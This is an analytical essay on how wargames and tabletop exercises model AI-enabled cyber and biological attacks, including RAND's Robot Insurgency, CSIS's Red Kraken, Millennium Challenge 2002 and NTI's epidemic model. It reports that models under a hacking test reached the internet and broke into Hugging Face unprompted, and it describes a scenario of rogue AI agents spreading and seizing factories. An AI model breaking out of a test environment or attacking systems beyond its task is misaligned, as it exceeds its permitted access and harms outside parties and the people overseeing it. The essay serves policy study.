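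The closest real case so far is in Minnesota, where hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in late July 2026. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that an operator in the town of Braham arrived one Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reported that the attackers probably wanted to cut the water pressure and perhaps contaminate the supply, and that the utilities mitigated the attack. So the attackers were willing to endanger thousands of households and reached the controls, but detection and response, the last of the five steps to mass casualties, still worked.

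AI could make it harder for defenders to cope by letting attackers hit many more places at once. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have seldom had broad and lasting effects. Attackers can't predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules hamper governments' own operations, and there are too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That would make a campaign against a thousand towns more feasible, but it would do less to help attackers predict what would happen to a particular town's water after they interfered with it.

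### Thirty years of "The Day After"

The format of RAND's recent exercises is much older than the worry about AI. In the 1990s, RAND ran an exercise six times over five months. Senior officials and telecommunications executives had to deal with attacks on information systems in a scenario where Iran came into conflict with the United States and its allies over Saudi Arabia. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* calls the method "The Day After", a name RAND had already used for studies of nuclear proliferation.

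CISA held the US government's first tabletops on AI security incidents in 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry met in Virginia in June, and about 150 met in San Francisco in September. They practised sharing information and coordinating a response to a security incident involving an AI system, a more ordinary problem than a mass-casualty attack. In January 2025, CISA used what it had learned to publish a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report such incidents and what the agency will do with the information. The playbook is a modest result, but most tabletops produce less, and many end with recommendations for others to carry out.

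Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, discusses an October 2026 Axios report that AI companies were themselves rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack on finance, internet access, power or water. They expected it within 6 to 12 months and were hurrying to brief members of Congress. Lawson points out that organisers have repeatedly staged exercises about a coming cyber disaster since the 1990s, yet in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile but argues that a company's disaster scenario can also work as marketing.

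Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust the 6-to-12-month forecast, but a weaker argument about AI itself. Earlier attackers faced the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, which AI agents may ease.

### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, like Viral Uplift, is a two-hour tabletop exercise in which participants play the US president's most senior security advisers. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) published the results in October in *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

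In the first move, a huge cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. In the second move, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems around the world and started to take over factories.

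Participants in all four runs spent much of the first move debating who was behind the attack, because the possible answers pointed to incompatible policies. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks.

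The CSIS participants had similar trouble. They hesitated over Russia and China, where the evidence was uncertain, but wanted to use military force immediately against Iran, which the intelligence agencies had blamed with high confidence. They used the word "kinetic", meaning physical force, 20 times in the Iran exercise, 6 times in the China exercise and twice in the Russia exercise. The Iran scenario also had by far the most deaths and the weakest adversary, so certainty about the culprit may not explain the difference. Harding and colleagues want further games that vary these factors separately.

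RAND's participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems selectively, but doubted that the government knew which systems those were or how to shut them down. Many of these systems belong to private companies, and some of the robots come from abroad.

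After the second move, every group wanted a way to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted an existing back channel to Beijing. One group noticed that the AI agents might control the telephone and internet networks that officials would need to organise these responses. In two groups, participants argued over whether to encourage the public to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others worried that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

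The back channel is probably the best of these ideas. It is cheap, governments can set it up in advance, and it would be useful even if China turned out to be responsible, since rivals close to war need a way to talk.

RAND's before-and-after design can't isolate the effect of learning that AI agents were responsible. The participants' policies changed after they learned this, but in the same briefing they also learned that the agents had spread worldwide and were seizing factories. Advisers would probably want stronger measures after that, whoever was to blame. To isolate the effect, RAND would have to hold the damage constant and change only the attacker's identity.

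It is also somewhat unclear whose judgement the exercise recorded. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 people in the fourth group had worked in government, but 11 of the 12 in the third group were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. When all four groups agreed, as they did about international cooperation, the mixture of people makes their agreement more convincing, but their agreement is weaker evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

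In July 2026, nine months after the report, OpenAI disclosed an incident that is a limited precedent for the scenario. Models undergoing a test of their hacking ability had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to complete the test, and they didn't spread through the world's power stations. But they attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to, which many people in 2025 would have considered the least believable part of RAND's scenario.

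Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups the tools that the first four groups asked for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, which would test whether those tools help. A group that identifies the attacker on the first day might respond much better, or it might still be unable to shut anything down.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise is about a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations. RAND ran it six times and reported on it in March 2026. Jim Mitre of RAND had already warned of a "splendid first cyber strike", according to The Washington Times (2025). Such a strike would be so thorough that the victim could no longer retaliate with cyberattacks.

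In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, officials can see the damage but don't know who caused it, while in RAND's Cyber Surprise, they know which country has the advantage and have to judge what it will do and how long the advantage will last. Better attribution, the main request in Robot Insurgency, would be little help in Cyber Surprise. Infrastructure that can survive a first strike and good intelligence about Chinese laboratories would be more useful there.

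US politicians usually assume that the United States is ahead of China. In July 2026, Michael McCaul, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, put China three to five months behind. That gap is short enough to justify a brief exercise for officials in which China leads.

### The European exercises

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran one session in the same format in each of three countries: Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports the results.

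The attackers were ordinary criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. To restrict it, ministers would have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a company they had promoted as a national asset. In the second move, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, and the government could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

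Participants had difficulty deciding whether the attacks were a national crisis or an unusually bad month of crime for the police to deal with. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how many attacks, or how much damage, would count as a crisis, so they debated this instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess how dangerous the model was and had to rely on the developer, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Some wanted to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies, while others wanted to share it widely, even with possible adversaries.

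Their priorities for addressing these problems were agreed thresholds, a review of how exposed essential systems are to AI-enabled attacks, government experts who can test models, and arrangements for working quickly with other countries. They found specific advice for the people most at risk more useful than broad public warnings. They also noted that a government that funds or buys from a developer can demand information in return.

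This last idea is practical, and a group that had faced only a foreign enemy might not have thought of it. But it helps only in the first move. A government has no contract with the unknown people who download an open-weight model, so after the second move, most of the useful work is protecting the targets.

With only one session in each country, national differences can't be separated from differences between the particular groups of participants, so Shamir and colleagues sensibly report the results together. The agreement between the three groups is interesting partly because their governments have different AI industries to protect, though all three groups were given the same story about a national champion.

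### An attacker that adapts

In May 2026, the US Army held a tabletop exercise about a 2027 war in the Pacific, in which an enemy used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reports that executives from 14 technology companies took turns suggesting how to handle the conflict, and officers questioned them. The enemy adapted in the briefing, but nobody made it respond to the executives' proposals, so bad suggestions had no consequences in the exercise.

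The exercise gave no definitive answers, but afterwards the Army was considering whether to let AI agents act with less human supervision during severe attacks, and it began to work out how much risk to accept at each level of danger. It also planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the 19 points in his notes was about a product, but an exercise in which technology executives supply the ideas was always likely to favour more AI. The Army's argument about speed is plausible, since people can't repair systems as fast as an automated attacker can find holes in them, but the exercise assumed attackers would be that fast and didn't test it.

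On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a wargame in which members of two US House committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the players included Representative McCaul, two other Republicans, a Democrat from Michigan and Puerto Rico's delegate. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China surrounds Taiwan with a military exercise that amounts to a quarantine, and US analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces need in order to deploy.

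The organisers trained the Red Kraken agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent also drew on studies of cyber strategy, including CSIS's own, and on a second agent that predicted what the Americans would do.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, false information and attacks on AI systems that plan deliveries. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

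In the first move, the lawmakers spread their defences across many targets. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and delayed them by three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. The lawmakers then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and computer services that connect shipping companies to their customers. In the third move, it targeted undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, and tried to corrupt the information people were using to make decisions. Red Kraken's aim throughout was to buy time for Beijing, and CSIS measured the damage in delays rather than deaths.

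The rules made the defenders' job very hard. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target, an attacker moving second could put five on each of four targets and win all four. If the defenders put all 20 on the ports, the attacker could win six other targets with three tokens each. Red Kraken appears to have chosen its attacks after the lawmakers had set their defences, so it would have found weak targets under almost any allocation. We can therefore infer little from its success about the lawmakers' judgement or the agent's skill. The agent's choice of targets is more informative, because an agent that only wanted to win as many targets as possible would have had no reason to keep returning to the ports.

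### What an AI opponent changes

Unlike a scripted attacker, Red Kraken could attack where defences were weak, so the lawmakers saw the consequences of their own choices. This makes the CSIS exercise a wargame, although CSIS also calls it a tabletop exercise.

Red Kraken seems to have had real freedom, but the organisers had fixed part of the plot in advance. Before play began, they gave reporters a summary that described several of the AI-related attacks, including a final one in which attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

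People have played the adversary in wargames since the Prussians, and they can adapt too, but an AI agent is easier to reuse. Former officials who understand Chinese strategy are scarce and get tired. An agent can play the same crisis a hundred times while the organisers change the amount of warning or the order of events. CSIS wants Congress to fund this kind of gaming and to test draft laws against an AI attacker.

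The CSIS account does not support the claim that the exercise showed how effectively an agent can imitate Beijing. That would require comparing the agent's choices with what China later does or with what specialists choose in the same position. CSIS also played the game only once. The agent had learned from documented operations, all of which had been discovered, so its choices may poorly reflect how China conducts operations that stay hidden. CSIS's own studies were also among its sources, so some of its strategy may simply repeat CSIS's theory of Chinese strategy.

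Playing more games against the same agent wouldn't correct these errors. Organisers could reduce them by building several agents from different sources, or by having human specialists play some of the games and checking whether the results differ.

*Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute, offers a possible model. A human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in the same Taiwan crisis. People played China and responded to each team separately, turn by turn. CSIS could reverse this arrangement by having human and AI teams play China against similar American teams.

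Red Kraken, an AI, played the attacker by deciding where to put tokens, and the game's rules determined the results. It never broke into any computer systems, so the exercise can't show how much better Chinese hackers would be with AI.

### Comparing attackers with and without AI

None of the tabletops above had a control group like the one in RAND's biological experiment. Their organisers wanted to know how officials would respond, and they could study that by assuming a capable attacker.

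The comparison should be easier in cyber than in biology, since people can carry out most of an attack for real on a practice network. Meta ran a version of it in 2024 while testing its Llama 3 model. It asked 62 employees, half experienced hackers and half novices, to attempt one hacking challenge with only the internet and then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group improved significantly. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have improved the second set of results, which makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing. But the model is now more than two years old, and it answered questions, whereas current agents do much of the work themselves.

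Researchers have also run large controlled comparisons in cyber wargames, though on a different question. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players, more than ten times as many as Robot Insurgency, to examine whether uncertainty about cyber technology makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous or makes leaders more careful. With that many players, an organiser could have half defend against an attacker that uses AI and half against one that doesn't, and see whether their decisions differ.

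Organisers rely partly on real incidents for evidence about attackers. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts the best-known one, a spying campaign in which Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90% of the work. If the hackers were limited by how much work people could do, and the remaining human work took as long as before, the same people could run 5 to 10 times as many operations (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10). This is an upper estimate. The percentage doesn't show whether the hackers reached anything they couldn't have reached without AI, and spying on a network is easier than using it to hurt people.

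Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend that governments hire more AI experts, strengthen critical infrastructure and continue wargaming while the capabilities and timing of AI-enabled attacks remain uncertain. A trial on a practice network would improve these games by giving organisers measurements of what an attacker can do. They would still have to guess at the last stage of the attack, because a practice network can show whether someone reaches the controls of a pump but not how soon an operator in a small town would notice that the water had stopped.

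## How design decides whether attackers or defenders prevail

In the CSIS wargame, Red Kraken probably saw where the lawmakers had put their defences before it chose its targets. If both sides had committed their tokens in secret, the other side might have won. In most exercises on AI-enabled attacks, the organisers made a similar design choice before play began that strongly influenced the result.

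Five of the organisers' choices matter most: when the story opens, whether anyone plays the other side, who judges success, how much time and how many resources each side gets, and which remedies the participants discuss. Organisers have to make these choices, but a reader who doesn't know about them can easily mistake part of the script for a finding.

### When the story opens

When NTI's 2025 exercise began, KILL-9 had already released its virus, which completed the fourth of the five steps to mass casualties. Suppose again that each step has a 50% chance of success. A group starting from nothing would cause mass casualties in about 3 attempts out of 100, while a group that had already completed four steps would do so in 50 out of 100. The two groups are equally capable, and their odds differ only because the organisers started the exercise at a later step.

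RAND's planning study opened at the other end, before the attackers had done anything, and stopped at the first step.

A late opening can also help the defenders. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military wargame, simulated a 2007 war against a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf. The scenario skipped the 17 days just before play began, while American ships and aircraft reached the Gulf unopposed. The enemy commander had planned to lay mines and fire on ships during that time. According to *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), the organisers didn't allow this because the US side could not have adjusted its own plans during the gap.

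### Whether anyone plays the other side

Leaving one side unplayed did not help the other side in either case. RAND's teams faced no defenders and still scored poorly, and KILL-9 killed 60 million simulated people even though nobody played it.

The outcome depends on what stands in for the side that has no players. In NTI's exercise, a script in which the attack succeeded stood in for the attackers. In RAND's study, a panel of judges looked for reasons each plan would fail, which is roughly what a very well-informed defender would do.

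When people play both sides, their choices produce much of the story. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI, is the best-documented example in this field, although it isn't about mass-casualty attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Teams often stole one another's AI models or algorithms, and the team losing the race often turned to military force. Unlike a scripted theft, these events are evidence of how players behave under the game's rules.

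Having a live opponent is not enough if the organisers can overrule the result, however, as Millennium Challenge showed.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The game ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million. It involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It combined live forces with computer simulations to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations.

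Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy commander. He concluded that the Americans were about to attack and struck first. His forces launched attacks from commercial ships and used other unconventional means, and the simulated battle group lost in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

The organisers then restored most of the fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses, but the organisers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they based their count on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the American force] to continue the exercise".

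From 29 July, the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his staff. The enemy had to switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could find and bomb them. When the US side lacked the forces to take four disputed islands, the organisers had the defenders of two of them surrender. American intelligence could not find the enemy commander in the simulation, so the organisers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. One version of the rules barred the enemy's ground forces, but not the Americans, from starting a fight at night.

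General Kernan, who headed the command that ran the game, gave the organisers' side at a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He confirmed that the fleet had been sunk but blamed the way the organisers had combined live and simulated forces. The real ships had to keep to peacetime sea lanes close to the shore, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions. The navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because, in the simulation, these were shooting at civilian traffic.

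If this is right, the design helped the attackers before it helped the Americans. Van Riper's account is a partial answer to this. He says that after the organisers found that the simulated ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, the naval expert removed every hit by such a missile and recounted, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But the recount didn't move the fleet back over the horizon, so nobody knows how the same attack would have gone against ships in their usual positions.

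Both men had a stake in the dispute. The organisers had overruled Van Riper, and Kernan had concepts to recommend to the secretary of defence. Van Riper also could not see the American side's information during the game. The two men agree, though, that the fleet was sunk and that the organisers then constrained the enemy. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the conclusions in advance, but conceded that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from the opposing commander's point of view.

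Kernan's main defence was that the organisers had a list of tests to get through. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, for instance, so if the enemy had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, the troops could not have waited for it to clear. Kernan said the aim of one raid was to see how fast a commander could plan, and that winning or losing mattered less.

Ending a game on its fourth day wastes the time of thousands of people, so the organisers had good reason to put the fleet back. But that doesn't justify treating the later American successes as evidence that the concepts worked, and Van Riper repeatedly warns against doing so in his report. The official 752-page report nevertheless called the loss of an entire carrier group "moderately unsuccessful", as The Spokesman-Review noted after the military declassified part of Van Riper's account. A better report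 would have recorded the sinking as one result, said plainly that the organisers had restarted the game, and assessed everything after the restart separately.

### Who judges success

RAND's judges required a plan to have no significant flaws to score even 7 out of 9. This is a demanding standard, since a real group might correct a mistake partway through or get away with it because nobody was watching. But a plan that looks fine on paper can also fail for a reason no judge thought of, so the method can either underestimate or overestimate a plan's chance of success.

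The scores also depended on what the attackers had to achieve in each scenario. Mouton and colleagues report that the judges considered the first scenario the hardest biologically, because anything less than complete success counted as failure. The second was the easiest, since its goals were modest and it was the only one that didn't require an agent that spreads from person to person. The three standard teams averaged 3.0 for biology in the hardest scenario and 4.9 in the easiest. If RAND had written four scenarios like the second, its attackers would probably have looked more capable, even with the same people and chatbots.

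Nobody graded KILL-9's plan. If NTI had first given it to RAND's eight judges, they would surely have found something wrong with it, and the attackers might have failed. If RAND had assumed that its best plan worked and fed the resulting outbreak into NTI's epidemic model, its attackers might have succeeded. RAND's finding that no plan was satisfactory therefore doesn't contradict the 60 million deaths in NTI's exercise, and neither result can be used to correct the other.

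### Time, resources and the 2025 epidemic model

RAND limited its attackers' time, while the organisers of Millennium Challenge gave the US side generous resources. The US side fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007, even if a batch due in 2008 had arrived early. Van Riper advised readers to draw no conclusions from the apparent success of the US missile defences.

In NTI's exercise, an epidemic model limited what the defenders could achieve. The model divides the population into groups, such as those who can still catch the virus, those who are infectious and those who have recovered, and uses equations to calculate how people move between them. It treats each of the World Health Organization's six regions separately. Severance and colleagues published the model's settings and marked which came from data and which were chosen for the scenario, so readers can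 see how the simulated disaster came about.

| Setting | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start | 2.4 | Data on 2022 outbreaks of the natural virus |
| Effect of masks, distancing and similar measures | 40% reduction from day 30 | Data from COVID-19 |
| Incubation and infectious periods | 4 days and 10 days | Data on the natural virus |
| Infected people who need a ventilator | 10% | Organisers |
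| Severe patients who seek treatment in time | 90% | Organisers |
| Survival without a ventilator, for those who need one | None | Organisers |
| Survival with a ventilator | 95% | Data on ventilated patients |
| Start of vaccination | Day 400 | Organisers |
| Speed of vaccination | 4 million doses a day | Organisers |
| Protection from one dose | 100% | Organisers |

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. It began at 2.4, and on day 30 the protective measures reduced it by 40%:

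2.4 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.44

An outbreak grows whenever this number is above 1, so this one had to keep growing. A hundred infected people would infect 144 others, who would infect about 207, and after ten such rounds there would be more than 3,800 new infections per round. To make the outbreak shrink, the measures would have had to cut the number by more than 58%:

1 − (1 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 0.583

With a 60% cut, the number would have been 0.96, and the original hundred would have led to about 66 new infections per round after ten rounds. A cut of 60% instead of 40% would therefore have turned a global catastrophe into a slowly dying outbreak.

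The choice to hold the cut at 40% for more than a year affected this result much more than the starting value of 2.4 did. The organisers took that value from outbreaks with peak values between 2.1 and 2.7, and a 40% cut would have left even the lowest of these at 1.26. Governments and frightened people would presumably do more as the deaths mounted. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns pushed the reproduction number of COVID-19 below 1 in many countries, so a cut of more than 58% is possible, though keeping it up for a year would be very hard. The participants had no chance to argue about the size of the cut, because the model fixed it and the story skipped that year.

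In the published case counts, cases doubled about every 10 days between the first and second moves, and about every 33 days between the second and third. The slower rate still amounted to 11 doublings in a year, which took the total from 363,333 to almost 857 million. These counts include everyone infected, even people with no symptoms.

The organisers also ruled out any effective treatment for the virus itself, leaving only ventilators. Adding up the six regions, the model had 658,226 of them for 7.9 billion people. Each patient needed one for 28 days, so in 400 days all the ventilators in the world could have treated at most 9.4 million people:

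658,226 × (400 ÷ 28) ≈ 9.4 million

One in ten infected people, nearly 86 million, needed a ventilator. If there had been one for every severe patient who sought treatment, the same number of infections would have caused about 12 million deaths rather than 60 million.

The 10% figure had the largest effect on the death toll. Severance and colleagues note that it is 200 to 400 times the rate of respiratory failure from untreated polio, a disease caused by a related virus. At polio's rate, about 210,000 to 430,000 of the 857 million infected people would have needed a ventilator during the whole pandemic, fewer than the number of ventilators in the model. Because the virus doesn't exist, the organisers had to make up a figure, and they chose one that made the virus catastrophic.

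Vaccination began on day 400, when the disaster had already happened. At the average rate of growth after the second move, a vaccine that arrived 300 days earlier would have found between one and two million cases instead of 857 million. Reaching everyone at 4 million doses a day would then take over five years:

7.9 billion ÷ 4 million ≈ 1,975 days, or 5.4 years

Severance and colleagues describe 4 million doses a day as close to the peak rate during COVID-19. This seems to be a mistake, since the world gave roughly 9 billion doses in 2021, an average of about 25 million a day. At that pace, everyone could have had a dose in under eleven months, and the outbreak would start to shrink long before then, once about 31% of people were immune. The slow rate had almost no effect on the 60 million deaths, because the exercise ended as vaccination began, but it made the outlook after the third move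 worse than necessary.

Some of the assumptions favoured the defenders. The vaccine worked perfectly after a single dose and its protection didn't fade. Hospitals quickly had as many ventilators as intensive-care beds, and paralysed patients were only a quarter as infectious as others. A few settings that favoured the attackers were still enough to produce a disaster.

### Dark Winter and the spread of smallpox

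Experts had already argued about numbers like these after Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise. Accounts usually say the organisers assumed each patient would infect ten others. Most other estimates were lower. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible for historic smallpox. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, based on an earlier study whose estimates ran from 4.52 to 10.1, so ten is only just defensible.

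The gap widens with every round of infection. If an outbreak starts with 100 patients and each infects three others, the third round contains 2,700 new patients. If each infects ten, it contains 100,000. Officials might well contain the smaller outbreak with vaccine they already have, but in the larger one they will probably run out and start arguing about closing state borders.

The assumption also changes how much vaccine a government thinks it should buy. In one calculation in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, quarantine and vaccination began on day 30, 100 initial cases grew to 4,200 in total, and the response required about 9 million doses. When each patient infected only two others, there were 1,548 cases in total and the response required about 3.3 million doses, even though it began 15 days later.

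Researchers disagreed partly because the evidence was old and partly because they read it differently. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* describes a meeting in April 2002 at which modellers, smallpox experts and policy specialists compared their assumptions. The modellers had interpreted the same statements about when a patient becomes infectious differently, which explained some of the most striking differences between their results. The timing matters because a patient too ill to leave bed will meet far fewer people than one who still feels well enough to go to work. There was also little reason to expect an old estimate to apply to a modern American city. According to *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?*, nobody knows how fast the disease would spread in a developed country, since that depends on how often people there come into contact.

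When the United States was planning to offer smallpox vaccine to as many as 10.5 million people, Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that some scientists saw little data to support vaccination on that scale. The magazine called Dark Winter the most serious of the outbreak scenarios. A number chosen to make an exercise challenging can thus become part of the case for a real programme. Anyone who cites an exercise to support a programme ought to give that number and say how the outcome changes when it is halved.

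### Which remedies the participants discuss

The list of options also affects who appears to win. None of the six options put to NTI's inquiry would have raised the 40% effect of the protective measures or delivered the vaccine before day 400. Participants could therefore conclude that prevention was essential, but they could not find out whether a better response would have saved more lives than better control of design tools. The scenario also made controls on any one design look weak by having investigators find that KILL-9 had drafted alternative plans, including one based on the 1918 influenza virus.

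The design of Millennium Challenge ruled out a diplomatic solution. Van Riper, playing the enemy commander, twice tried to open talks with the Americans and got nowhere. He accepted that the organisers could not let negotiations succeed, since they had thousands of troops waiting to practise an invasion. But his character then decided that war was coming anyway and attacked the fleet. By leaving the other side no alternative, the organisers had helped cause the attack that embarrassed them.

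An open-ended question avoids this problem but can leave proposals untested. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could propose whatever they liked, but nobody had to find out whether the ideas would have worked. A fixed list at least makes people compare the same measures, and organisers can reduce its bias by including one or two options from outside their own field.

### The case for a scripted disaster

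Organisers of pandemic exercises can reasonably reply that a contained outbreak would leave leaders with nothing to decide. If Ankovia's health services had stopped the virus within a month, the fourteen participants in Munich would have had little to discuss. A scripted disaster ensures that participants reach the hard questions in the time available. Kernan made a similar argument about Millennium Challenge when he said that an exercise can't be left open-ended.

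The reply justifies starting the exercise with a bad situation better than it justifies ending with a particular death toll. NTI's participants could have held the same inquiry after the second move, when 9,715 people had died and investigators already knew that KILL-9 had used design tools. The extra 60 million deaths made the inquiry feel more urgent but gave its members no new information about which safeguards work.

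Another problem arises when organisers present what they put into an exercise as one of its findings. The foreword to NTI's account says that the scenario "exposed the devastating consequences" of misusing AI in biology, but the organisers had chosen those consequences. Severance and colleagues also report that participants thought current capabilities for containing outbreaks could not manage such a risk effectively. That may well be true, and COVID-19 is decent evidence for it, but the exercise is not, because its model predetermined that containment would fail.

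### The exercises compared

| Exercise | When the story opens | Opponent | What settles the result | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | After the release of smallpox | None | Script and an assumed rate of spread | The virus, which was still spreading at the end |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | With the US fleet already in the Gulf | A live commander, then increasingly a script | Simulations, which the organisers overruled | The attackers, then the US side after the organisers stepped in |
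| RAND planning study, 2023 | Before the attack | None | Judges looking for flaws | The absent defenders: no plan was satisfactory |
| Munich, 2024 | During the pandemic | None | Script | The virus at first, then the vaccine |
| NTI at Munich, 2025 | After the release | None | Epidemic model with fixed settings | The attackers |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | After the first deaths | None | Script | The AI agents, which were still advancing at the end |
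| Red Kraken, 2026 | During a crisis over Taiwan | An AI agent | Token rule that favoured whoever moved last | The attacker, which delayed US forces |
| *Intelligence Rising*, 2020–2024 | Before any attack | Rival teams | The players' choices and the game's rules | No fixed winner |

Only *Intelligence Rising* left the outcome fully open throughout. Millennium Challenge left it open for a few days, until the result became inconvenient. The Red Kraken game let both sides choose freely, but its rules gave the attacker a large advantage. RAND's planning study was open in a narrower sense, since the judges were free to give a plan a 9, but no team could show that its plan worked.

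An exercise leaves the outcome open if both sides can change what happens next, the rules allow either to win, and the organisers accept the result. It can still begin after a successful attack, as long as the players can affect how bad it gets. NTI already had a working epidemic model, so it could easily have let participants choose how strict the protective measures should be, imposed an economic loss for each extra point, and run the model on their choices. Some groups would have stayed below 58% and lost tens of millions of people, while others would have gone above it and had to decide how long their citizens would tolerate the measures.

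## What the exercises can establish about real risk

If NTI's participants had chosen the protective measures themselves, the exercise would have tested the response better, but it would not have shown how likely the attack was. Estimating the real risk also requires knowing how many groups like KILL-9 try such an attack and how many get as far as releasing a virus.

### Risk as a product

The simplest way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

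expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success at every step × deaths if all steps succeed

The middle term is the product of the chances of succeeding at five steps: planning, acquiring materials, producing a weapon, delivering it, and getting past detection and response. Each chance applies only to attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that people who manage the laboratory work are probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely than average to manage the rest. Multiplying the average chances for all attackers would therefore underestimate the risk.

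Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups a year make a serious attempt. Their chances at the five steps are 40%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 20%:

2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.004

That is one successful attack every 250 years. If each attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 400 deaths a year. Suppose a chatbot doubles the chance of producing the weapon, from 10% to 20%.

| What else changes | Expected deaths per year |
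|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 |
| Suppliers tighten their checks, which halves the chance of acquiring materials | 400 |
| Twice as many groups try, because the work looks easier | 1,600 |
| The groups that needed the chatbot are half as good at delivery as the others | 600 |

The total doubles only in the first row. A laboratory trial could measure the chatbot's effect on production perfectly without showing whether the risk had stayed the same or quadrupled.

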